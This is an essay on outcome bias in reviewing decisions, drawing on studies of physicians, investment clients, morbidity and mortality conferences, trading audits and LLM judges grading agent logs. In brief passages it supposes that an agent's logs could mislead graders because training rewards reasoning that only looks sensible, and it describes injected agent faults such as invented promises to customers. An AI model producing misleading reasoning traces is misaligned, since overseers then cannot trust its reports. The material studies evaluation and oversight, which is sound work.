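In another experiment, the outcome affected students' judgments more than the quality of the decision did. Students imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with each to receive $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the proportion in the other, "mystery" deck was unknown. The classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching is sensible after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but less sensible after a red card. So a classmate who switched after losing the first draw made a better decision than one who switched after winning it. Yet of the 29 students who read that both draws won, 13 became more willing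 to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

### Physicians judging physicians

*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) reports a medical version of the experiment with 112 anesthesiologists. The researchers took 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anesthesiologists were more likely to judge the care inadequate when the injury was permanent. The cases came from a large study of closed malpractice claims. According to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, the investigators examined reviewer bias because their conclusions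 about substandard care depended on independent reviewers.

Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) compared clinicians' reviews of identical care when the patient died and when the patient survived. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, from the medical blog St Emlyn's, quotes their findings. In some cases, clinicians were markedly more critical when the patient died, but a third case, about chest pain, showed no such effect. Banham-Hall and Stevens warned that reviewers may miss errors when a patient survives, and that hospitals may wrongly tell families that an error killed their relative.

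Neither experiment shows whether a bad ending lowers the grade or a good one raises it, which requires a group of reviewers who don't learn the ending. Plaum, Visser and colleagues included such a group in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* (2024). They sent four short emergency cases to 191 Dutch physicians and randomly assigned each case a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. The cases were designed to range from excellent to poor care. For three of the cases, the table gives the share of physicians who called the care adequate.

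| Case | Intended quality of care | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abdominal pain** | Good | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| **Trauma** | Below average | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| **Chest pain** | Poor | 24% | 8% | 5% |

When physicians weren't told the outcomes, they ranked the three cases as the researchers intended. When they were told, they gave below-average care that turned out well almost the same rating as good care that turned out badly (43% and 44%). In the abdominal pain case, the bad outcome lowered ratings more than the good outcome raised them. In the chest pain case, where ratings could hardly go lower, the good outcome had the larger effect.

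In the fourth case, a headache that the physician had managed excellently, ratings were similar with every ending. The reviewing physicians also showed hindsight bias. Those who saw no ending put the chance of a bad outcome in the abdominal pain case at 15%, while those who saw a bad ending put it at 32%. For the headache, the estimates stayed between 7% and 8%. Plaum and colleagues suggest this is because everyone recognized that a bad outcome was rare in that case. Knowing the outcome probably influences reviewers most when the odds and the standard of care are debatable, as they usually are in research.

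Supervisors also grade trainees from such accounts. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues gave 62 supervisors of Dutch general practice residents six cases in which the resident overlooked a second plausible diagnosis. In one, the resident treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The case ended either with the antibiotics working or with the patient deteriorating because of a clot. Scores averaged 6.26 after favorable endings and 5.25 after adverse ones, on a scale where 6 is the lowest pass.

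The bias would have been hard to detect from the supervisors' comments alone. The supervisors made more criticisms after an adverse ending (2.35 on average, compared with 1.80), but about 97% of their points concerned the diagnostic process, not the result. Many of these criticisms may have been fair, since the resident had made the same mistake in both versions. The bias affected how many faults the supervisors raised and how heavily they counted them. Written reasons let others check whether a criticism is correct, but they don't show whether the reviewer would have made it after a better ending.

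Knowing the outcome can also affect graders who count specific faults instead of giving an overall score. *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino, 2016) asked physicians in a society for improving diagnosis to look for cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors in thinking, in eight ambiguous cases. The physicians reported twice as many biases when the ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present. A grader who knows that an agent's paper failed could similarly report more reasoning errors.

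Knowing the outcome may change a grade partly by drawing the reviewer's attention to certain facts. When the outcome was good, Baron and Hershey's students gave more weight to the arguments for a physician's decision to operate, though the researchers found no such shift for patients' decisions or for diagnostic tests. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, observed something similar in focus groups of doctors discussing a psychiatric case. Halfway through the discussion, the researchers revealed that the case had ended in a suicide, a homicide or no incident. Doctors who heard about a homicide began to emphasize passages about the risk to others, which they had given less attention before. These results are preliminary and come from only ten people, but they suggest how a reviewer can quote the record accurately and still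 give a biased account of it.

### Clients who reward luck

Investment experiments can let the evaluator know the whole strategy. In one, students at a Dutch university worked in fixed pairs for five rounds. Each round, an adviser received 100 points of a client's money and could stake any part of it on a gamble that paid 3.5 times the stake with probability one third and nothing otherwise. The client saw how much the adviser had risked and could then pay a reward of up to 100 points.

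Clients who had to pay before learning the result gave about 19 points on average, whether the gamble later won or lost. Clients who paid afterwards gave 29 points after a win and 11 after a loss. They already knew the odds and the stake, so the result gave them no new information about the adviser's choice.

A wish to share winnings does not seem to explain why clients paid advisers more after a success. If clients had been adjusting rewards to their own wealth, they should also have paid less after bigger losses, and they did not. In a follow-up survey, no money changed hands between client and adviser. Participants rated their satisfaction with the decision and with the outcome separately, and they still rated the same decision higher after a success. Good results helped the adviser more than bad results hurt.

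In a third experiment, clients first told the adviser which of five strategies they wanted, from very conservative to aggressive growth. Even after stating this standard in advance, they were more satisfied when the adviser ignored it and made money than when the adviser followed it and lost money. Average satisfaction was 1.1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, with zero as neutral.

Later experiments by other researchers tested how advisers respond to such ratings. An adviser chose between a safer and a riskier option with the same expected return, knowing which the client preferred. Ratings without consequences raised the share of advisers' choices that matched the client's preference to 76%, from 67% when nobody rated the advisers.

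When the ratings determined the advisers' pay, clients rated them mostly by results. On a seven-point scale, clients gave advisers 5.5 for above-average returns and 3.7 for below-average returns, compared with 4.7 for following the client's preference and 4.3 for ignoring it. When clients also saw a ranking of other clients' returns, the gap in ratings between good and bad returns widened to 5.7 against 3.1, and advisers followed the client's preference only 57% of the time, down from 76%. In cases where adviser and client preferred different options, that rate fell from 70% to 39%.

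Outcome bias explains only part of this fall. The ranking also made advisers follow their clients' wishes less often when ratings had no effect on pay, even though it had not made those ratings more biased. However, advisers who got clearer feedback on their choices followed their clients' wishes more often. Developers who train research agents on grades that depend on luck should expect some of the same trouble, because the training would reward gambles that happened to succeed.

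### What a language model does with the verdict

An LLM judge is a language model that grades text or agent logs. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such a judge learns a run's result. In the study, agents had to write a test for a known software bug that would fail while the bug was present and pass once it was fixed. The agents could run their tests on the faulty code but never saw the fix. Yan and colleagues later ran each test against the real fix and made further checks, and 208 of 1,255 runs succeeded.

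The main judge, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, read each log and rated five aspects of the work, such as how well the agent had reproduced the bug. Yan and colleagues measured how well these ratings separated successful runs from unsuccessful ones, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

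The judge's AUC was 0.728 when it saw only the log. The researchers then gave it the result of the visible check, which is whether the submitted test ran and whether it failed on the faulty code. This raised the AUC by 0.103 (95% confidence interval 0.061 to 0.149), to 0.831. A smaller judge that reasoned before scoring gained 0.071. Showing the main judge the real fix made no clear difference, although the fix seems more useful to know.

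Whether this gain is bias depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to predict which tests work, the verdict is legitimate evidence. All 208 successes were among the 722 runs whose test ran and failed on the faulty code. Ranking those 722 above the other 533, using no other information, would give an AUC of about 0.75 on these runs, higher than the judge achieved by reading the whole log. (A statistical model that Yan and colleagues fitted to the verdict got only 0.668, but it had to predict results for software projects it was not fitted on.) So the judge could improve its AUC a great deal without understanding the agent's work any better.

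Knowing the verdict biases a judge who is grading the process. The people running the evaluation already have the verdict, so they need to know what the judge's score adds to it. Yan and colleagues added the score to a statistical model that already contained the verdict and the cost of the run. The blind score, given without seeing the verdict, raised the AUC by 0.050, and the informed score, given after seeing it, raised the AUC by 0.056. When the model also contained the blind score and its interactions with the verdict, the researchers could not distinguish the informed score's contribution from zero. They conclude that the judge was mostly restating the verdict. Hiding the verdict therefore lost very little information, because an analyst could combine it with the blind score afterwards.

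This study differs from Baron and Hershey's experiment because the verdicts were true rather than randomly assigned, and the agents could often see them by running their own tests before submitting. An agent that submits a test after seeing it fail to run has made a poor decision, and a judge is right to count that. A cleaner test of outcome bias would attach different verdicts at random to the same log and check whether the process ratings changed. AUC cannot separate bias from skill here, because a judge that simply marks down failed runs will also appear more accurate. The study is also narrow. It covers one type of programming task and uses judges of modest size, and 91% of the successes came from two software projects.

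Judges can also go wrong by seeing only the result. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent handled refunds correctly, then inserted a single fault into copies of its runs. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without checking whether the customer was eligible. Four of the six fault types left the final reply to the customer unchanged.

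A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four types, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs equally often, because their requests and replies were identical to those in the faulty runs. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

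The model was worse at telling these faults from correct runs when it had the full log but was told to judge only the reply. Its flag rate on the faults then exceeded its rate on the correct runs by 69 percentage points, compared with 100 when it checked each step. The step-checking judge still missed most cases in which the agent added an invented promise to the reply, and a smaller model with the same instructions flagged every correct run as faulty. These were artificial faults in a simple task, and errors of research judgment will be harder to find. But the comparison with correct runs is worth copying, because without it a judge that flags too much can appear to be good at finding faults.

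### When the result is evidence

The outcome can be legitimate evidence of how good a decision was, because a reviewer rarely knows everything the decision-maker knew or did, and bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do. Baron and Hershey accept this, and in a later paper (1992) they criticized other researchers for calling judgment by outcomes a bias without showing that it was one.

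Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic form of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The fallacy would be to argue that bad decisions usually end badly and this one ended badly, so it was probably a bad decision. Lipshitz is right that the conclusion does not follow. The result can still change the odds that the decision was bad, by an amount that depends on how much doubt the record leaves.

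The log may not make clear whether the agent that dropped its hypothesis after a null result ran the small test or the large one. With the earlier numbers, a dropped hypothesis later proves true 21% of the time after the small test and 4% of the time after the large one. Once the grader knows whether the hypothesis proved true, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that the agent ran the small test.

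| Chance of the small test, from the log alone | If the hypothesis proves false | If the hypothesis proves true |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 45% | 83% |
| **10%** | 8% | 35% |
| **1%** | 0.8% | 5% |

When the log contains almost no information about the test, learning that the agent dropped a true hypothesis is strong evidence of haste. When the log makes it 90% likely that the agent ran the large test, the same news is a reason to look again, but the agent was still probably careful. At 99%, the news hardly matters. Learning that the hypothesis was false changes little in any row.

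The objection is therefore strongest when the record is incomplete. A reviewer whose chart omits much of the care has some reason to consider how the patient did. A grader with a complete log of tool calls and outputs has much less reason to consider the result, except on points the log leaves out, such as reasoning the developer withholds. The result also deserves more weight if the log may be misleading, as it might be when an agent's training rewards reasoning that looks sensible. Even then, the grader would usually do better to find the missing information than to infer it from the result.

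For the objection to hold, graders must also count the result only once and give it roughly the right weight. A grader who raises their estimate of the risk because of a bad result, then marks the decision down again for ending badly, has counted the result twice. Few people can do the calculation above in their heads, and the roulette experiment suggests that people give outcomes weight even when the correct weight is zero. Some participants may not have believed the instructions. If so, graders who receive a complete log may also imagine facts outside it.

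Knowing the outcome can also help a reviewer find a fault that the record confirms. If an agent's finding fails to replicate because of a bug, and the log shows that the agent read an error message about the bug and ignored it, that justifies a lower grade. The reviewer still has to judge how noticeable the message was among everything else in the log, and hindsight bias affects that judgment.

Results from many decisions can also help graders set the standard for later ones. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing from a deck of unknown composition, where each card gives the player information about the next draw. If hypotheses dropped after small tests often turn out to be true, graders should demand larger tests in future, but this is no reason to lower the grade of an agent that could not have known the pattern.

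### How well the remedies work

Hiding the outcome from reviewers has the clearest measured effect. In Plaum and colleagues' study, it removed a penalty of 40 percentage points from good care that ended badly, and unearned credit of 12 points in the trauma case and 16 points in the chest pain case. But reviewers must not be able to guess the outcome. If a hospital sends them only cases that went wrong, or an agent's log stops abruptly at the decision point, they may infer it.

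Rating a case twice helps only if the reviewer gives the first rating before learning the outcome. In van Sassen and colleagues' study, supervisors who already knew the outcome scored each resident, wrote feedback and then scored again without referring to the first score. The two rounds of scores did not differ significantly. In Hadjioannou and colleagues' focus groups, doctors committed to a plan before they learned the outcome, and they kept to it afterwards. But they became less confident when the outcome surprised them, and those who learned that nothing bad had happened viewed the original clinicians' plan far more favorably. This suggests that reviewers can keep to a judgment they recorded before learning the outcome, but that any appraisal they make afterwards will shift.

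Warnings and instructions have done less to reduce the effect of knowing the outcome. In one experiment, Baron and Hershey told students that the physician did not perform the operation and had only the information the students had read. They also excluded the ratings of students who thought the outcome should count. Ratings were still 2.9 points higher on the 60-point scale when the outcome was good. The effects in a similar earlier experiment were 3.5 to 5.0 points, so the instructions may have helped, but the students and some of the cases were different. The students also expected physicians whose patients had done well to be slightly more competent in future.

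In Aiyer and colleagues' much larger sample, only 44 people said that the outcome should not affect the rating. Success still raised their ratings by 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 and 1.10 for the two versions of the case in the full sample. The confidence interval for the 44 runs from 0.21 to 1.08, so their belief might have reduced the bias substantially or not at all. The proper test would compare people warned directly about outcome bias with people who were not, and none of these experiments did that.

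The evidence on listing arguments and alternatives is also indirect. Baron and Hershey's students rated the main arguments for and against each choice, but only after rating the decision. They remained biased even by the second or third case, when they knew the list was coming. Listing the alternatives before learning the outcome might reduce the bias, but these experiments did not test that. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before the rating reduced outcome bias. A grader reading an agent log could first write down what the agent was trying to learn and which options it had.

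Experience seems to offer reviewers little protection against being biased by knowing the outcome. Years of practice made no difference in Plaum and colleagues' study, nor did seniority in Banham-Hall and Stevens's, although Aiyer and colleagues cite one study in which senior people were less biased. Hospitals therefore can't rely on assigning their most senior reviewers to the cases that ended worst to prevent this bias.

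## Morbidity and mortality conferences and the effect of group discussion

Everyone at an M&M conference knows how the case ended, and the outcome is usually why the department is discussing it. The meeting therefore has little protection against outcome bias. But colleagues can correct a misreading, supply a missing fact or argue about what good care would have been. Someone grading decisions needs to know whether such discussion makes the judgments more reliable.

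### From Codman's cards to a required meeting

Codman's cards were part of the End Result System, which Xiong and colleagues call the first systematic record of patients and their complications. Codman used it to monitor rates of complications and death, which requires counting everyone treated, including the patients who did well. The conferences that surgical departments adopted in the early 20th century kept the discussion of bad results, but that discussion alone doesn't show how many patients were treated.

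The body that accredits American residency programs has required morbidity and mortality conferences since 1983, and surgical programs must hold them weekly. France made them mandatory in 2010 for surgery, cancer care, anesthesia and intensive care, according to *Implementation status of morbidity and mortality conferences in Austrian hospitals*.

The focus has meanwhile moved from the individual to the system. *Improving surgery* (Russell, 2021) describes the surgeon as now a crew member rather than the captain of the ship. *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies* (Aaronson, Wittels et al., 2015) reports a survey of 151 American emergency medicine programs, in which 35% gave discussing adverse outcomes as the main aim and 31% gave finding system errors. Only 17% chose finding errors in thinking, the aim closest to decision review.

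### How a session runs

*Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) describes the monthly meeting of ear, nose and throat surgeons at the University of Michigan. Doctors submit all complications, deaths within 90 days of surgery, unplanned returns to the hospital or operating room within 30 days, and near misses. The department's quality leaders typically choose three cases for the hour-long meeting. They pick cases in which someone departed from standard practice, the right practice was unclear, or doctors could learn from the complication.

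The trainee most closely involved presents each case for ten minutes using a standard set of slides. The slides cover what happened, why the department chose the case, the patient's history, possible contributing factors such as cognitive biases, the apparent cause, relevant research and suggested actions. A moderator then leads five minutes of discussion. The department keeps a database of cases that called for a change to its systems so it can track what came of them.

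A presenter who was involved in the case knows details that the chart omits, but may feel ashamed. A trainee who presents also depends on the senior people in the room. De Vos and colleagues suggest that, instead of presenting, those involved could help prepare the case and comment from the audience. They also advise departments to record who will do what, how and by when, and to avoid conclusions such as "be more careful next time." The meeting doesn't normally end in a grade, and De Vos and colleagues prefer that moderators have the group discuss how the work is done rather than debate in hindsight whether the outcome was preventable.

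### Cases that never reach the meeting

Suppose doctors in a department make 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are sound and 100 are poor. Sound decisions end badly 5% of the time and poor ones 20% of the time. At its morbidity and mortality conference, the department discusses every case that ended badly.

| | Ended well, not discussed | Ended badly, discussed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
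| **Poor decision** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Total** | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

Sound decisions account for 45 of the 65 cases at the meeting (69%), even though poor decisions are four times as likely to end badly. Anyone who assumes that a bad outcome reflects a poor decision will therefore be wrong about most of these cases. Participants never discuss 80 of the 100 poor decisions. Even if they judged every case perfectly, they would find that 31% of the decisions they discussed were poor, about three times the true rate.

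This selection also makes it harder to identify causes by counting, because the meeting has no baseline for comparison, such as the random cases in the Royal College of Physicians' outside reviews. Anthropic's selection of moments where AI researchers went wrong raises a similar problem.

Real conferences also miss many complications and deaths. *Identification of Surgical Complications and Deaths*, by Hutter, Rowell and colleagues, compared a weekly surgical conference with a national program in which a nurse reviews a sample of operations. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the nurse found complications in 29% of 1,439 cases, while the conferences covered complications in 6%. The nurse counted 28 deaths, and the conferences covered 14.

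Surgeons at a hospital in Leiden now discuss every patient discharged in the past week, whether or not anything went wrong, and every patient scheduled for the next. De Vos and colleagues, who work there, think this gives staff a better sense of how often things go well, though they offer no measurements. Discussing scheduled patients can also help decision review, because if someone writes down the team's opinion of each plan, the department has a judgment made before anyone could know the outcome.

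### What observers heard

*Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) covers 332 case discussions at four American teaching hospitals in 2000 and 2001. Trained resident physicians sat in and noted whether each case included an adverse event, whether an error had caused it, and whether the participants discussed the error as an error.

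| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases observed** | 100 | 232 |
| **Average length** | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| **Share of time on audience discussion** | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| **Cases with an adverse event** | 37% | 72% |
| **Harmful errors discussed as errors** | 48% | 77% |
| **Errors attributed to a particular cause** | 38% | 79% |

The percentages work out to about four minutes of audience discussion per case in surgery and five in internal medicine, where invited speakers took up 43% of the time. But surgeons discussed many more cases. UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003) estimates that a regular attendee would hear 44 discussions of errors a year in surgery and seven in internal medicine.

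The internists were also more likely to discuss other people's mistakes. Four of the ten cases in which they discussed an error involved other specialties, such as radiology, compared with nine of 80 in surgery. Leaders of both kinds of meeting rarely said outright that they were discussing an error, and rarely acknowledged having made one.

The observers could count only errors they recognized from the presentation. Errors that a presenter left out completely did not enter the percentages, so the true share of errors that were discussed was probably lower. The study is also old, and when it was published, a patient-safety specialist at UCSF said that many conferences had already changed.

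### Better discussion and better care

One common format is SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation), which came to medicine from high-risk industries. For the agent that dropped its hypothesis, the situation would be that it abandoned its main claim after one null result. The background would include the 30% prior and the test's 40% chance of detecting a real effect. In the assessment, reviewers would try to explain why the agent did not run the larger test, and they might recommend requiring a power calculation before any agent acts on a null result. The Royal College of Surgeons of England recommends SBAR, but *Learning from orthopaedic complications and adverse events in a district general hospital* reports that reviews are often still unstructured.

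As de Vos and colleagues describe it, Canada's Ottawa M&M model goes beyond the presentation to include case selection, structured analysis, a facilitator, participants from several professions, a summary of the lessons and a formal route for passing problems to a quality committee. This route addresses a frequent complaint that departments discuss a case, note its lessons and move on without changing anything.

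A structured meeting format does seem to change what people say. Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, describe a surgical department that adopted one. The share of complications that most participants judged avoidable then rose from 23% to 54%, and the share they thought likely to have causes before the operation rose from 7% to 26%. Samost-Williams and colleagues take this to mean that participants recognized problems they had previously missed. The format could also have prompted participants to find fault, and the study had no control group that might distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the number of complications judged avoidable in such a meeting depends heavily on its format.

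Attendees also tend to prefer structured meetings. After Dermody and colleagues introduced their slide template, the average rating for how clearly presenters explained the choice of case rose from 3.55 to 3.92 out of 5. The average rating for corrective actions, the part most likely to affect future patients, rose less, from 3.61 to 3.80. These averages come from 127 responses before the change and 61 after it.

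There is much less evidence that patients benefit. *Mortality review 2023 update* (Mitchell, Maillie and colleagues, 2023) found 22 articles on attempts to improve such programs. Most reported surveys of attendees, and only a few measured harm to patients. Nearly all compared results before and after a change, and Mitchell and colleagues suspect that unsuccessful attempts went unpublished. *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* (Steel, Janda and colleagues, 2024) also found too little evidence to recommend a best format. But it excluded studies that reported clinical outcomes, so it can't show that no such studies exist. It mentions controlled studies that found fewer complications and deaths, though their methods were too limited to support firm recommendations.

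One heart surgery program in the review by Samost-Williams and colleagues rose from one star to three in a national rating after it started monthly team conferences. But the conferences were part of a larger improvement project, and a program that starts with the lowest rating has a good chance of improving anyway.

### Whether discussion makes judgments more reliable

People who have heard the same discussion can still disagree widely. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (2009), surgeons and trainees voted anonymously on 22 cases, with about 49 voters per case. On average, 50% of the voters saw some problem with the quality of care, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across cases. Coin tosses would have given a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the voters did distinguish between cases. But these figures imply that a single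 vote had a reliability of only (0.23² − 0.07²)/0.25 ≈ 0.2, about as low as for reviewers who read charts alone.

Residents were more likely than senior surgeons to see a problem, but senior surgeons were more likely to call the care controversial or inappropriate. A meeting without a vote may never reveal these differences. *Electronic Voting to Improve Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* names hierarchy as one of the main obstacles to standardized discussion.

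To measure the effect of discussion, researchers in one experiment had 13 physicians complete 741 structured implicit reviews of 95 hospital records. Every patient had suffered a severe adverse event related to an abnormal laboratory result, such as a very low potassium level. The physicians rated each record independently, discussed it in pairs to clear up factual discrepancies and differences of opinion, and then rated it again. The researchers calculated the reliability of the ratings within pairs and between physicians from different pairs.

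| | Within a pair, before → after | Across pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether medical care caused the event** | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| **Overall quality of care** | 0.35 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

After talking, the two physicians in a pair agreed with each other much more, but they agreed barely more with physicians in other pairs. The figures for overall quality can be read as shares of the variation in ratings. After the discussion, 17% reflected differences between records that all the pairs recognized. Another 41% (0.58 − 0.17) reflected opinions shared only within a pair, up from 21% before. Most of the individual disagreement that disappeared had become disagreement between pairs.

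A hospital that checked agreement only within pairs would badly overestimate the reliability of its reviews. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the within-pair agreement of 0.58 into a reliability of 0.73 for the pair's average rating. That figure is too high because the pair now shares many of its errors, and counting the shared opinions as error lowers it to about 0.22. The average rating of two physicians from different pairs who had not yet discussed the record would be slightly more reliable, at 0.25. On these numbers, a hospital with two reviewers should collect both ratings before the reviewers discuss the record.

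Even before discussing a record, members of a pair agreed with each other more than strangers did, presumably because they had learned each other's standards by discussing earlier records. A small team grading agent logs could likewise develop standards that only its members share, and its rising agreement would look like better grading.

### Discussion and confidence in TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports what looks like a better result for discussion. To test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, the study needed reliable human judgments for comparison. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals that a Claude model had written in response to 45 prompts. For each prompt, four of them scored the proposals independently, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or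 strong.

Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the opposing pair, which had held a separate discussion. Agreement was 53% before discussion, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 68% after discussion among judgments made with strong confidence. The 15-point rise reflects both the discussion and the restriction to strong-confidence judgments, and the full paper reports results that separate the two. The number of comparisons is in brackets.

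| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| **Medium** | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| **Strong** | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| **All judgments** | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which went from 53% to 49% across all judgments, a difference well within chance. Before discussion, counting only strongly confident judgments raised agreement from 53% to 59%. After discussion, agreement among strongly confident judgments was 68%. The rise from 59% to 68% could be chance, because the margin of error on that difference would be about 16 points if the comparisons were independent. More than half of the confident preferences after discussion came from one researcher, and three of the ten gave none.

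The results for all judgments are close to those of the experiment with physicians. If ratings follow a bell curve, two reviewers with a reliability of *r* agree on which of two cases is better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. The physicians' reliability across pairs was 0.14 before discussion and 0.17 afterwards, which would correspond to about 54% and 55% agreement. The main difference between the studies is that the physicians' figures include every review, whereas the 68% figure leaves out more than four fifths of the comparisons.

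Discussion may still have made the researchers' confidence more informative. Strong judgments matched the opposing pair only 3 percentage points more often than weak ones before discussion, but 22 points more often afterwards. A researcher who discovers a misreading or hears a good objection has reason to become less confident, and one who remains confident has at least faced a challenge. Baig and colleagues also averaged the two partners' scores from before the discussion and got 57% agreement. They conclude that discussion adds something averaging does not, although the comparison rests on only 44 preferences from averaged scores and 58 from discussed ones.

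The effect of discussion also depends on why people disagree. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes and so bring the judgments of separate pairs closer together. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. If one pair settles such a disagreement by compromise, another pair may well settle it differently.

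For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that researchers agree with these 92 preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60% of the time. Choosing clear cases makes sense for testing AI models, but someone grading an agent's whole log must also judge the unclear decisions, and 77% is too optimistic an estimate of agreement on those.

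### What a conference is good for

A group can use discussion to agree on a standard for future cases rather than a verdict on the present one. In *A prospective evaluation of inter-rater agreement of routine medical records audits* (2020), Mafra, Miraglia and colleagues studied this at a hospital in São Paulo, where 24 staff checked whether charts contained adequate information. At their meetings, the auditors rated each item of a chart shown on a screen by holding up a green, red or yellow card, then discussed disagreements until they had a common rule. Afterwards they audited other charts independently.

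The auditors agreed fully on 71% of items, and the odds of agreement rose by 17% from each quarterly audit to the next. When at least one auditor had missed the meeting, the odds were 27% lower, which would reduce 71% agreement to about 64%. There was no control group, and auditors who skip meetings may also be less careful. The items were also simpler than judgments about the quality of a decision. Still, the auditors rated the charts separately, so compromise over a particular chart can't explain their agreement. Graders of agent logs could hold such meetings about practice logs, provided that all the graders attend and the practice logs are not among those they later grade.

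Conferences can also help staff find the cause of an error. Dermody and colleagues describe a patient who did not get the treatment a doctor had ordered to prevent blood clots. The hospital's software dropped such orders when a patient moved from surgery to a ward. Residents had known about this for years and worked around it. Within two weeks of the conference, the hospital had fixed the software for all patients. One case was enough because staff could confirm the fault by examining the software, regardless of the patient's outcome. A reviewer could likewise discover from a single agent log that a context summary had deleted the figure for a test's statistical power.

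A rate or a ranking can't be checked this way. Suppose one surgeon operates on 100 high-risk patients, makes no poor decisions and has complications in 20% of cases. Another operates on 100 low-risk patients and makes poor decisions in 30 of them, with complications in 10% of those cases and 2% of the rest. A conference that discusses every complication would review 20 of the first surgeon's cases and about four of the second's, so ranking the surgeons by these counts would wrongly place the first below the second. A laboratory that compared its agents by how often their runs were discussed could make the same mistake and penalize whichever agent it had given the hardest problems.

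## How trading decisions are audited against benchmarks

Auditors of trades can often use a counterfactual benchmark instead of an expert's opinion, because they can look up what a stock cost when the manager made the decision and how the manager's other options did afterwards. Hospitals rarely have a good estimate of how a surgeon's patients would have done under someone else's care, which they would need to compare two surgeons fairly. Two analysts who use the same prices and the same benchmark will give a trade the same grade, though somebody still has to choose the benchmark and luck still affects the result.

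### The cost of carrying out a decision

Suppose a portfolio manager decides to buy 10,000 shares when the price is $50. The trader buys 8,000 of them at an average of $50.20, but the price rises further before the trader can buy the other 2,000. At the end of the month the stock is at $51.

Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, proposed comparing a manager's real portfolio with a paper portfolio, an imaginary one that holds everything the manager decided to buy, priced at the time of each decision and with no trading costs. The implementation shortfall is the difference between the two portfolios' results.

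| | Paper portfolio | Real portfolio | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shares and price** | 10,000 at $50.00 | 8,000 at $50.20 | |
| **Gain when the price reaches $51** | $10,000 | $6,400 | $3,600 |

The shortfall is $3,600 before fees, or 0.72% of the $500,000 that the manager meant to invest. The trader lost $1,600 of that by paying $50.20 instead of $50 for each of 8,000 shares. The other $2,000 is the $1 a share that the fund would have gained on the 2,000 shares it never bought. Older measures of trading costs left out such missed trades.

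The $10,000 paper gain comes from the decision to buy, and the $3,600 from its execution. In practice the division is less clear. If the manager had told the trader to pay no more than $50.25, the missed $2,000 would result from the manager's limit. If the trader had been free to pay more but waited too long, it would be the trader's responsibility. An auditor needs the manager's instructions as well as the prices to tell these cases apart.

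The cost of the missed shares also depends on what the stock did later. If the price had ended at $49, failing to buy 2,000 shares would have saved $2,000. The total shortfall would have been −$400, and the same trading would have looked like a small success. An auditor grading one order should therefore rely mainly on the $1,600 and consider missed trades only as an average over many orders.

The benchmark also has to start when the manager makes the decision. If the manager decided at $49.80 but sent the order two hours later, at $50, the delay cost another $2,000 on 10,000 shares. An order record that begins at the trading desk leaves out this cost, but a decision journal with reliable timestamps would include it.

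Many firms use a different benchmark, the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of the day's trades in the stock, weighted by size. But a large buy order raises the average that the auditor compares it against. If the trader's 8,000 shares made up half the day's volume and the other half changed hands at $50.10, the VWAP would be $50.15. By this measure the trader overpaid by 5 cents instead of 20. A trader can also match the VWAP with little risk by buying a little all day, even when the price is climbing and the manager wants to finish quickly.

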